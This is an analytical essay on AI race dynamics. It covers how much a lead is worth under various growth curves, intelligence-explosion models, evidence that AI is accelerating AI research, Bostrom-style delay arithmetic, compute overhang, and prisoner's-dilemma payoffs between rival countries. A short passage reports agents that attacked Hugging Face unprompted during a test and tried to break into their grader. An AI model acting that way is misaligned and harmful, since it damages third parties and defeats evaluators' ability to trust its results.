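| How capability grows | When | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | Always | 1.26 |
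| Doubles every 4 months | Always | 2 |
| Doubles every month | Always | 16 |
| Accelerates towards a date T | A year before T | 1.33 |
| Accelerates towards a date T | A month before T | 5 |
| Accelerates towards a date T | A week before T | About 18 |
| Rises by a fixed amount each month | A year after the start | 1.5 |
| Rises by a fixed amount each month | Ten years after the start | 1.03 |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody knows which row real AI will resemble. But they show that the size of the gap in capability today is a poor guide to its size later. On the accelerating curve, the leader's system would be only a third more capable than the follower's a year before T. Eleven months later it would be five times as capable, even though the lead in time had not changed.

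*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that, in recent years, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, while developers have increased the computing power they use to train models four- to five-fold each year. Together these are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold annual increase in computing power. At that rate, a seven-month lead is worth roughly four to five times as much computing power.

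Ord points out that AI progress could become dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate, if it ran at ten times its former speed. A four-month lead would then equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half the participants saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

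A ratio also means little unless we know what it measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly for decades. But chess ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of winning have grown exponentially.

The same problem arises with the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, which was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes eight points a ratio of about 3,000. They also estimate how many points a developer gains by using more computing power, and by that estimate eight points is equivalent to using only about 3.4 times as much. A government could not tell from either number whether the leader would win a war. It would have to know what the better system can do that the worse one cannot prevent.

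### The leader's window

No real curve reaches infinity, so at some point the leader must slow down. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and a shortage of data for learning certain skills. If both developers face the same ceiling and climb at the same pace, the follower reaches it L months after the leader and the gap closes.

The gap may close very late, though. Suppose that a developer's capability is 1 a month before T, and that a ceiling stops it at 30, about a day before T. When the leader reaches the ceiling, a follower four months behind has a capability of about one quarter, so the leader is about 120 times as capable. Two months later, the leader is still about 60 times as capable. Even a week before the follower reaches the ceiling, the leader is about eight times as capable, and the follower does almost all its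 catching up in the last few days.

The leader would therefore have nearly four months to make its advantage permanent. This makes it much harder to defend the premise that a country could turn research into working weapons before its rivals did. Hacking might be quick enough, but four months is a short time to build the drones and interceptors Aschenbrenner envisions, even for a superintelligence that controls robots.

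An advocate of racing could reply that the two developers might not face the same ceiling. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence, perhaps because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. The follower might then stop at a lower level than the leader and never catch up. But it might equally well stop at a higher one, and then the leader's early start would have gained it very little.

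### Why a lead may shrink as everyone speeds up

So far we have assumed that the follower stays exactly L months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar assumption in 2019, when he argued that even a slow takeoff could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later decided that this was a mistake and explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

His original argument was that during the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length. A project that kept its discoveries secret could therefore hold such a lead for a few years and become able to dominate everyone else.

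How long a lead in secret ideas lasts depends on how fast the rival discovers ideas, so it was a mistake to treat it as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 120 ideas its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 120 ideas a year, it is a year behind. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 1,200 ideas a year, and the same 120 secrets keep it only about five weeks behind. The leader has to add secrets ten times as fast to stay a year ahead.

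Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, it will still be three seconds ahead at full speed, though the distance between them will have grown. The formulas above are based on this case. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use, most of the acceleration is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. The leading car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

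Unlike a very fast takeoff, a slow one may help the follower, because progress is more likely to come from many places at once. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up less than research, so secrets would last longer, relative to the pace of progress, than they did in the nineteenth century. He was unsure whether this would offset the shrinking lead.

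Christiano's position is less opposed to this than one might expect. He accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that anything as small as a company could do it. This is a significant concession to the American argument about China. It also suggests that progress may spread more easily between companies than between the two countries. Companies in the same city hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, whereas export controls are meant to keep China from sharing in some of the gains.

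### What would make growth accelerate

When AI does AI research, better AI can do more of it, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Ord explains how economists represent this, using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. The rate at which A improves is proportional to

(number of researchers)^λ × A^(1 − β)

The number λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers working at the same time will duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are themselves AI systems, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so the rate of improvement becomes proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth accelerates if the exponent is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β.

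Passing this threshold does not by itself make a short lead valuable. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. If the exponent is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite after two years. If it is 1.2, each takes 87% as long, and A becomes infinite after nearly eight years. Both are intelligence explosions, but the milder one leaves much more time for theft, copying and diplomacy.

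Past technological progress gives some reason to doubt that there will be an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. According to their review, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study of AI research found that past software progress would not sustain an acceleration by itself. Any acceleration would have to come from the extra research that better AI can do. Ord describes a less obvious source of acceleration that Eth and Davidson also considered. An AI could make its successor slightly quicker to train, which would bring forward the next improvement, and so on.

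The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest sceptical works, argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible, partly because good ideas become harder to find. This is a strong objection to the view that an explosion must follow as soon as AI can improve itself. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea in 1965, thought it "unquestionably" would. But diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, because growth still accelerates as long as λ is greater than β. The disagreement is about how large these two numbers are, and nobody has measured either of them well.

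Ord adds that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but somebody has to design and train each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, capability can never become infinite by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. Even a generation time that keeps falling may not fall fast enough. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years, but if they lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

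He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but it is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Training a better model from scratch takes months, and inventing a new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades.

He considers it quite plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start exponential, at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential at the pace of machines, and then level off. If the doubling time fell from 12 months to one, a four-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.26 at first and 16 at the peak, and the factor would fall back towards 1 as growth levelled off.

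The minimum generation time would largely determine the height of that peak. A follower four months behind is less than one generation behind if a generation takes six months, but more than eight generations behind if it takes two weeks. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times. These reports would be more useful than another benchmark score for estimating what a lead is worth.

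### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. His account deserves attention because he can see unreleased models and internal research that outsiders cannot. He also has a commercial interest in people thinking Anthropic's products are powerful, though he was using the claim to argue for slowing down.

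Cunningham and colleagues collect more specific evidence of acceleration, most of it from the companies:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Staff surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview said that AI made them about four times as productive.
- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in April 2026, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025.
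- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure mostly shows that the company thinks AI coding is worth paying for. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers in general, who estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff.

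To find out whether such gains are large enough, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. Their test multiplies three numbers:

1. How much algorithms improve in response to more research effort. They set this at 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much more research effort a developer gets from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch index.
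3. How many points a developer gains from better algorithms. They put this at 6.5 points each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1. The first number is 6.5, so the second, which is unknown, has to be more than 1/6.5. This means each point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

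Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach 15% per point, AI would have to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion.

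The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the first number becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point has been worth about 4%. The data therefore allow either answer, though "not yet" has rather more support.

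The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain from each extra point in a model's score is probably rising. A model that can take over a whole research task saves more time than one that finishes a programmer's sentences, even if it scores only a little higher. Amodei says there was a sharp change in mid-2026, which an average over the whole period would not show.

It may be hard to spot the start of an intelligence explosion from the speed of progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research much as epidemiologists model a disease, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. In the model, the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. AI can also improve rapidly while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending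 more. Ord warns that growth rates can rise every month without the growth curve approaching a vertical line. A government that waits for proof of an explosion may therefore wait too long, but it may also start racing unnecessarily if it treats every impressive year as proof.

Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it has begun. If half the computing cost of training a model comes from a process that AI cannot improve, AI can never cut the total cost by more than half. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are of much use, in which case a shortage of chips would limit the gains. Some obstacles are political. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

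In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, since an AI could build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective computing power.

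Even if AI progress does accelerate, some abilities might improve faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed ahead at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything people do. Some kinds of hacking fit this description, since an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in has worked. Testing a new submarine detector takes longer because somebody has to build it and take it to sea. A country with a four-month lead might then be several generations ahead in attacking computers but only four months ahead in finding submarines.

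## Timing: how near transformative AI must be, and whether sooner is better

A country can gain from racing only if it still has time to change who builds transformative AI first and its advantage lasts until the technology arrives. Anyone who recommends racing therefore needs a view about when transformative AI will arrive. That date is separate from takeoff speed, since AI could match human researchers in 2028 and then improve slowly, or match them in 2050 and then improve very fast.

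Other people want transformative AI to come soon, whoever builds it. They think its benefits are too large to postpone, or that waiting would make it more dangerous.

### When a sprint can change the order

Suppose a government subsidises chip factories that take four years to build, and its rival needs ten years to match them. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the factories will be unfinished, and if it arrives in fifteen, the rival will have caught up. The factories can affect who comes first only if transformative AI arrives between four and ten years from now.

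Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so the government has to weigh probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that it arrives within four years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the six years after that, and a 50% chance that it comes later, then the factories have at most a 30% chance of mattering, but the government pays for them in every case.

Racing too early wastes money, but the political harm may be greater. A country that has spent years trying to hold its rival back will find it harder to persuade that rival to accept limits on both of them. In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warns that leaders who expect an existential contest within a few years could rationalise almost anything to win it. He compares this to the Cold War fear that countries would fall to communism like dominoes, which led the United States to support coups in Latin America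 and to fight in Vietnam. If AGI is ten years further off than Aschenbrenner claims, governments have ten more years to work on alignment and build trust. They would then not need desperate measures, such as nationalising AI companies or restricting foreign researchers, which could stifle the collaboration that safety research requires.

If transformative AI is only a year away, a sprint has little time to add computing power, because developers have already installed or ordered most of the chips they will use and new power stations would not be finished in time. A government could still tighten security at its laboratories or give one developer the computing power of several. Better security protects an existing lead, so it would do little for a country that was behind.

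The case for sprinting is therefore strongest at some middle distance, and the right distance is different for each policy.

### Export controls and the date

The value of American export controls depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. The controls hold China back while it cannot make or otherwise obtain enough advanced chips, but they also give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought American products. If transformative AI arrives before China can supply itself, the United States will have its advantage in computing power when it matters most. If it arrives later, the United States will have given up sales and may face a stronger Chinese chip industry than it would have without the controls.

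Anthropic thinks the timing is favourable. In May 2026 it said it expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028. It cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these estimates are right, the export controls will still be working when transformative AI arrives.

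But the percentages don't show when China will have enough chips, because they compare Huawei with a competitor that is itself growing quickly. If Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed the same, Huawei's share would fall from 4% to 2%. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from tighter controls.

Anthropic doubts that the controls have pushed China to develop its own chips, since Beijing launched its "Made in China 2025" strategy and a large chip investment fund years earlier. This is good evidence that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, but it doesn't show how hard China would have tried if its companies could still buy freely from Nvidia.

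If transformative AI arrives in 2028, chip export controls have to work for about two more years, but if it arrives in 2040, they have to work for fourteen, and China is a large country with strong reasons to overcome them. Someone who expects the later date might still support the controls to keep chips from the Chinese army now, but that argument is separate from the need to be first.

### How far apart the forecasts are

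AI companies tend to give early dates. Anthropic forecasts a "country of geniuses in a data center" for 2028. Its co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of that year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect similar statements from 2025 or earlier. Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put human-level AI three to five years away.

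Academic and industry researchers have given much later dates. In a survey Kannegieter cites, AI researchers on average gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and of automating all labour only in the 2100s. The survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026, and some critics think respondents were more optimistic about AI than those who did not respond.

The same researchers gave dates at least forty years apart for the two events, so forecasts can differ widely even when people agree about the technology. An AI that does the work of AI researchers could start an intelligence explosion while robots still struggled to fold laundry. The earlier date matters more for the argument about decisive advantage, because a country that ignored its rivals until AI could automate every job would be too late.

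Kannegieter disputes Aschenbrenner's prediction that AGI could arrive by 2027. He argued that it relied on several unproven assumptions: that existing models could reason, that developers would not run out of good training data, and that they would stop models from inventing facts. As evidence, he noted that GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits. The best model at the time scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%.

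Much of this evidence is now out of date. Models have long since passed that score on the puzzles, and by 2026 they were finding software vulnerabilities on their own. Two of his points have lasted better. Much expertise has never been written down, so a model cannot learn it from text. Small error rates also compound over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot notice its mistakes will complete a hundred-step task only 37% of the time.

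His policy advice does not depend on the technical evidence. As long as there is a good chance that AGI is ten or more years away, a government should prefer measures it would not regret in that case. This clearly favours better security at laboratories over a crash programme that provokes a rival into starting its own.

### The benefits of an early arrival

The simplest argument for speed is that AI might save people who are now dying. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that if AGI would bring great benefits, it is better to have them earlier, other things being equal. But a developer that hurries may build a less safe system.

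In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. He asks what would be best for people alive today and leaves out the interests of future generations.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If somebody builds it and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year in rich countries, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

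(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This figure depends on how much people would gain and how they value the distant future. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, and a discount rate of 3%, which makes a year of life count for 3% less for each year of waiting. These assumptions give very different thresholds for the same choice between launching now and never launching.

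| Life after a successful launch | Risk below which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years on average | 97% |
| 60 more years on average | 33% |
| 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 more years, twice as good as life now, discounted at 3% a year | 72% |

Even 33% is a very high risk. But all these thresholds compare launching now with never launching, and few people in the debate about racing want never to build superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite worldwide ban, seem to favour building it eventually. Racing would probably change only the date, by a few years, so the question is how much those years matter.

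### How much safety a year's delay must buy

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom. That makes 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Let f be the fraction of those deaths that transformative AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.75f% of living people. If the delay also lowers the risk of extinction by r percentage points, it saves an average of r% of living people. It therefore saves more lives than it costs when

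r > 0.75f

If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.38 points if AI would prevent half of all deaths, and 0.075 points if it would prevent a tenth. Introducing new treatments slowly makes little difference to these thresholds, because a year's delay still moves the whole process back by a year.

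By the same threshold, a race that brings AI forward by a year saves lives on balance only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than 0.75f percentage points.

AI can save the people who would die during the delay only if the launch succeeds, so if there would still be a 20% risk of extinction after the delay, the bar falls by a fifth, to 0.6f. The bar rises if waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI would have removed, such as new pandemics.

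The formula also counts all deaths equally, though most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give the people it saved another ten years each, while extinction would take forty from the average person. Measured in years of life, the bar would then be a quarter as high. But if AI could make the old young again, death would take about as many years from them as from anyone else, and the bar would return to roughly 0.75f.

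The bar is also an average over people with very different prospects. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying this year is about 0.07%, it is around 0.07f points. For someone with a 10% chance, it is 10f points. A policy worth the risk for the second person may be far too risky for the first. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

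How much risk is acceptable depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A developer could therefore take a gamble that is sensible for itself but bad for everyone else.

### How long to wait

Under the formula, it is worth waiting until another year would cut the risk by less than the bar. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 2.5 percentage points, the fifth by 0.79 and the sixth by 0.59. If AI would prevent all deaths, it is worth waiting five years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 2.4%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, it is worth waiting thirteen years.

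Faster safety research does not always justify a longer wait. A two-year wait would be enough if each year removed 90% of the remaining risk, while even a short wait would lose more lives than it saved if each year removed only 2%. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more elaborate models, where the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

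Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading fits Bostrom's simple model better than his later ones, in which he often recommends a pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI, since they can then study the real system before they release it. He assumes this research will progress very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then waiting months or a few years before using it widely.

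Bostrom's plan assumes a burst of safety progress during the pause, which nobody has measured. Without that burst, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI in order to pause there. The plan also works only if developers can stop at that point, and they might not be able to in a close race. A developer that hurried and then could not pause would have lost time for safety work before AGI without gaining any from a pause.

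Bostrom also thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for superintelligence if it became clear that other medical advances would slow ageing by 90% within five years. Advances in narrower AI could therefore weaken the case for hurrying, by providing some of the cures without the risk. He says this is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

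### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. Suppose that for each person alive today we count k future people who will exist if humanity survives, and that a short delay postpones their births without preventing them. Extinction then costs 1 + k lives for every living person, while a year's delay costs no more than before. The bar falls to

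0.75f / (1 + k)

If humanity kept its present size and lifespan for another thousand years, k would be about 12 and the bar would be about 0.06f points, so even a small improvement in safety would justify waiting a year.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, takes this reasoning much further, starting with what looks like the strongest possible case for speed. A civilisation that settled the 10 trillion or so stars in our region of the universe might support 10 billion people around each. Even on this estimate, the lowest of the three he discusses, every second of delay loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives.

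Yet he concludes that people who want to create as much happiness as possible should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of what could be achieved in a billion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would more than make up for that loss. On this view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

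The two papers give opposite practical advice because they answer different moral questions. Bostrom already said in 2003 that someone who cared only about people who exist or will exist anyway should put more emphasis on speed, so that those people live to see the benefits. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best date overall would also depend on other important factors.

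Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people who might have existed never do. But even without Bostrom's astronomical numbers, giving future people some weight greatly lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. Anyone who thinks the next few generations matter even a tenth as much as the present one has a reason to accept some delay. Someone who gives future people no weight should still want to wait a year if that year's work would cut the risk by a percentage point.

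The disagreement then depends largely on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research can reduce the danger. If the total risk of extinction is below 0.75% and AI would prevent nearly all deaths, no year of delay could benefit living people on balance, because there isn't enough risk to remove. If the risk is 10% and two years of work would halve it, each year removes an average of 2.5 percentage points, more than three times the 0.75 points needed even if AI would prevent nearly all deaths.

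### Unused computing power

Some advocates of speed think transformative AI would be safer if it arrived early. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. He thought an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang" (quoted in Lovely, *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*).

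A compute overhang is computing power that developers could use to improve AI but have not yet used. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and developers stop training larger models for three years, they can use eight times as much computing power as soon as they resume. Capability might then advance as much in months as it otherwise would have in three years, and people would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between.

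Bostrom lists a buildup of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire. It would happen because chipmakers would keep producing chips while developers stopped. If governments also limited chip production, the buildup would be much smaller. The argument therefore applies more to badly designed pauses than to slowing down in general.

A commenter in *Sam Altman*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether an early start would reduce the overhang. In 2023 developers could still increase their spending enormously, so if AGI had arrived then, its owner could have bought many more chips and improved it very quickly. On this view, the overhang is smallest when developers are already using nearly as much computing power as they can afford.

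Altman's own plans created another difficulty. A year after his essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely points out that a larger supply of chips would increase the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid. The expansion has continued, though on a smaller scale. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing power up to 2030 by a quarter. In November, after midterm elections in which data centres had been a major issue, its finance chief said the company would keep building to meet customer demand (*OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, The Indian Express).

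OpenAI could reply that chips add to an overhang only if they sit idle, and that it uses its chips as soon as it gets them. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but a company can switch chips from serving customers to research when research becomes the better use. Even if every data centre were busy, the first automated researchers would still have a great deal of computing power available to them. OpenAI is buying more chips, whereas someone mainly worried about a sudden takeoff would want fewer chips as well as an earlier start.

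Altman also said that an early start would make coordination easier. In 2023 there were few leading developers, and they knew each other. But commenters on his essay thought that the release of ChatGPT had made OpenAI's competitors hurry, which was unlikely to encourage cooperation.

Even if hurrying slows the takeoff, it uses up time before the takeoff to gain time during it. Reaching AGI three years sooner to make the takeoff one year longer is worthwhile only if a year of work during the takeoff is more valuable than three years before it. It might be, since researchers would have much better systems to study, but that depends on whether safety research needs those systems.

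### Better models to study

A delay would achieve less if safety researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that researchers who study a weak system often cannot tell whether their results will hold for a stronger one. OpenAI has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

This argument supports speed only until models are good enough to study, and Amodei thinks they now are. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares trying to make those models safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability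 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, so he has proposed that developers slow down.

His earlier and later views are consistent, because a delay gives researchers more time with whatever AI exists at that point. A year's delay in 2023 would have given them another year with GPT-4, while a year's delay in 2026 gives them another year with systems that misbehave in more relevant ways. In July, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

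Amodei may have been too dismissive of a pause in 2023. Legislators could have used the time to write laws, and companies could have secured their laboratories, since neither task required better models to examine. But his argument is fairly strong for technical research.

The need for better models is a strong reason to go faster only if researchers have run out of important things to learn from the models they have. If Amodei is right that current models are a gold mine for research, they have not. The next generation will usually be more useful still, but if that were reason enough to speed up, it would justify going faster until the systems were too dangerous to study.

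### Speed and who provides it

None of the three arguments gives a reason to prefer one country or company. A cure saves the same number of people no matter who finds it, and any developer that used idle chips would reduce the overhang. Safety researchers need access to capable models, but the developer's nationality matters to them only if it affects that access.

Someone who cares only about speed should object to some policies that advocates of racing recommend. Export controls delay the cures if a Chinese developer would otherwise have come first, or made discoveries that everyone could use. Secrecy also delays them, because each developer has to rediscover what the others already know.

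An advocate can argue that the United States should both develop AI as fast as possible and stay ahead of its competitors. But the lives that AI might save are a reason only for speed. To justify staying ahead, the advocate has to show that it matters who develops the technology first, for instance because one of the competitors would keep the cures for itself or use the technology to dominate the others.

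## Rivals: whether others are racing and whether they would stop

Many people who would like AI to develop more slowly still want their country to race, because they believe that if it holds back, somebody else will win. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its competitive edge over China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The argument combines three claims about the rival:

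1. It is racing now.
2. It would carry on if we stopped.
3. Nothing we do affects its choice.

Whether rivals are racing and whether they would stop if we did are separate questions, though easy to confuse. A rival that is not racing today might start because it sees us racing, and one that would carry on after we stopped might still slow down. Anyone deciding whether to race therefore has to consider how rivals will respond.

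### Two countries and four outcomes

Suppose our country and a rival each choose whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the view of people who favour racing. Higher numbers are better, and our country's payoff comes first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. We therefore do better by racing whatever the rival does, and the rival can reason the same way about us. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

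Racing can remain each country's best choice even if a race is far more dangerous than its advocates admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would increase several risks at once, including nuclear war and a takeover by misaligned AI, so they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. Each country still does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The greater danger gives both countries more to gain from an agreement, but neither a reason to hold back alone.

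They next argue that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, so they lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if a dominant strategy must do strictly better whatever the rival does. Racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and still does better if the rival races, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Holding back becomes attractive only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

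The table below shows how our best choice changes with our payoffs.

| Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone | Our best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless the rival is certain to hold back |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if the rival is likely enough to |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Race only if the rival is likely enough to hold back |
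| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Hold back |

In the last two rows, a race between the two countries is worse for us than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may well be right, since human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave it out of their numbers. If racing alone is still worth 4, the countries are like two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each country then has a reason to convince the other that it will never hold back, which is dangerous if both succeed.

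Whether racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint depends on what the winner gets. Someone who expects safe AI and permanent military superiority will rate racing alone at 4. Someone who expects the lead to fade, or who thinks a country racing alone could still lose control of its AI, might rate it at 2. They could recommend opposite policies even if they agreed about everything China is doing.

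### How much trust restraint needs

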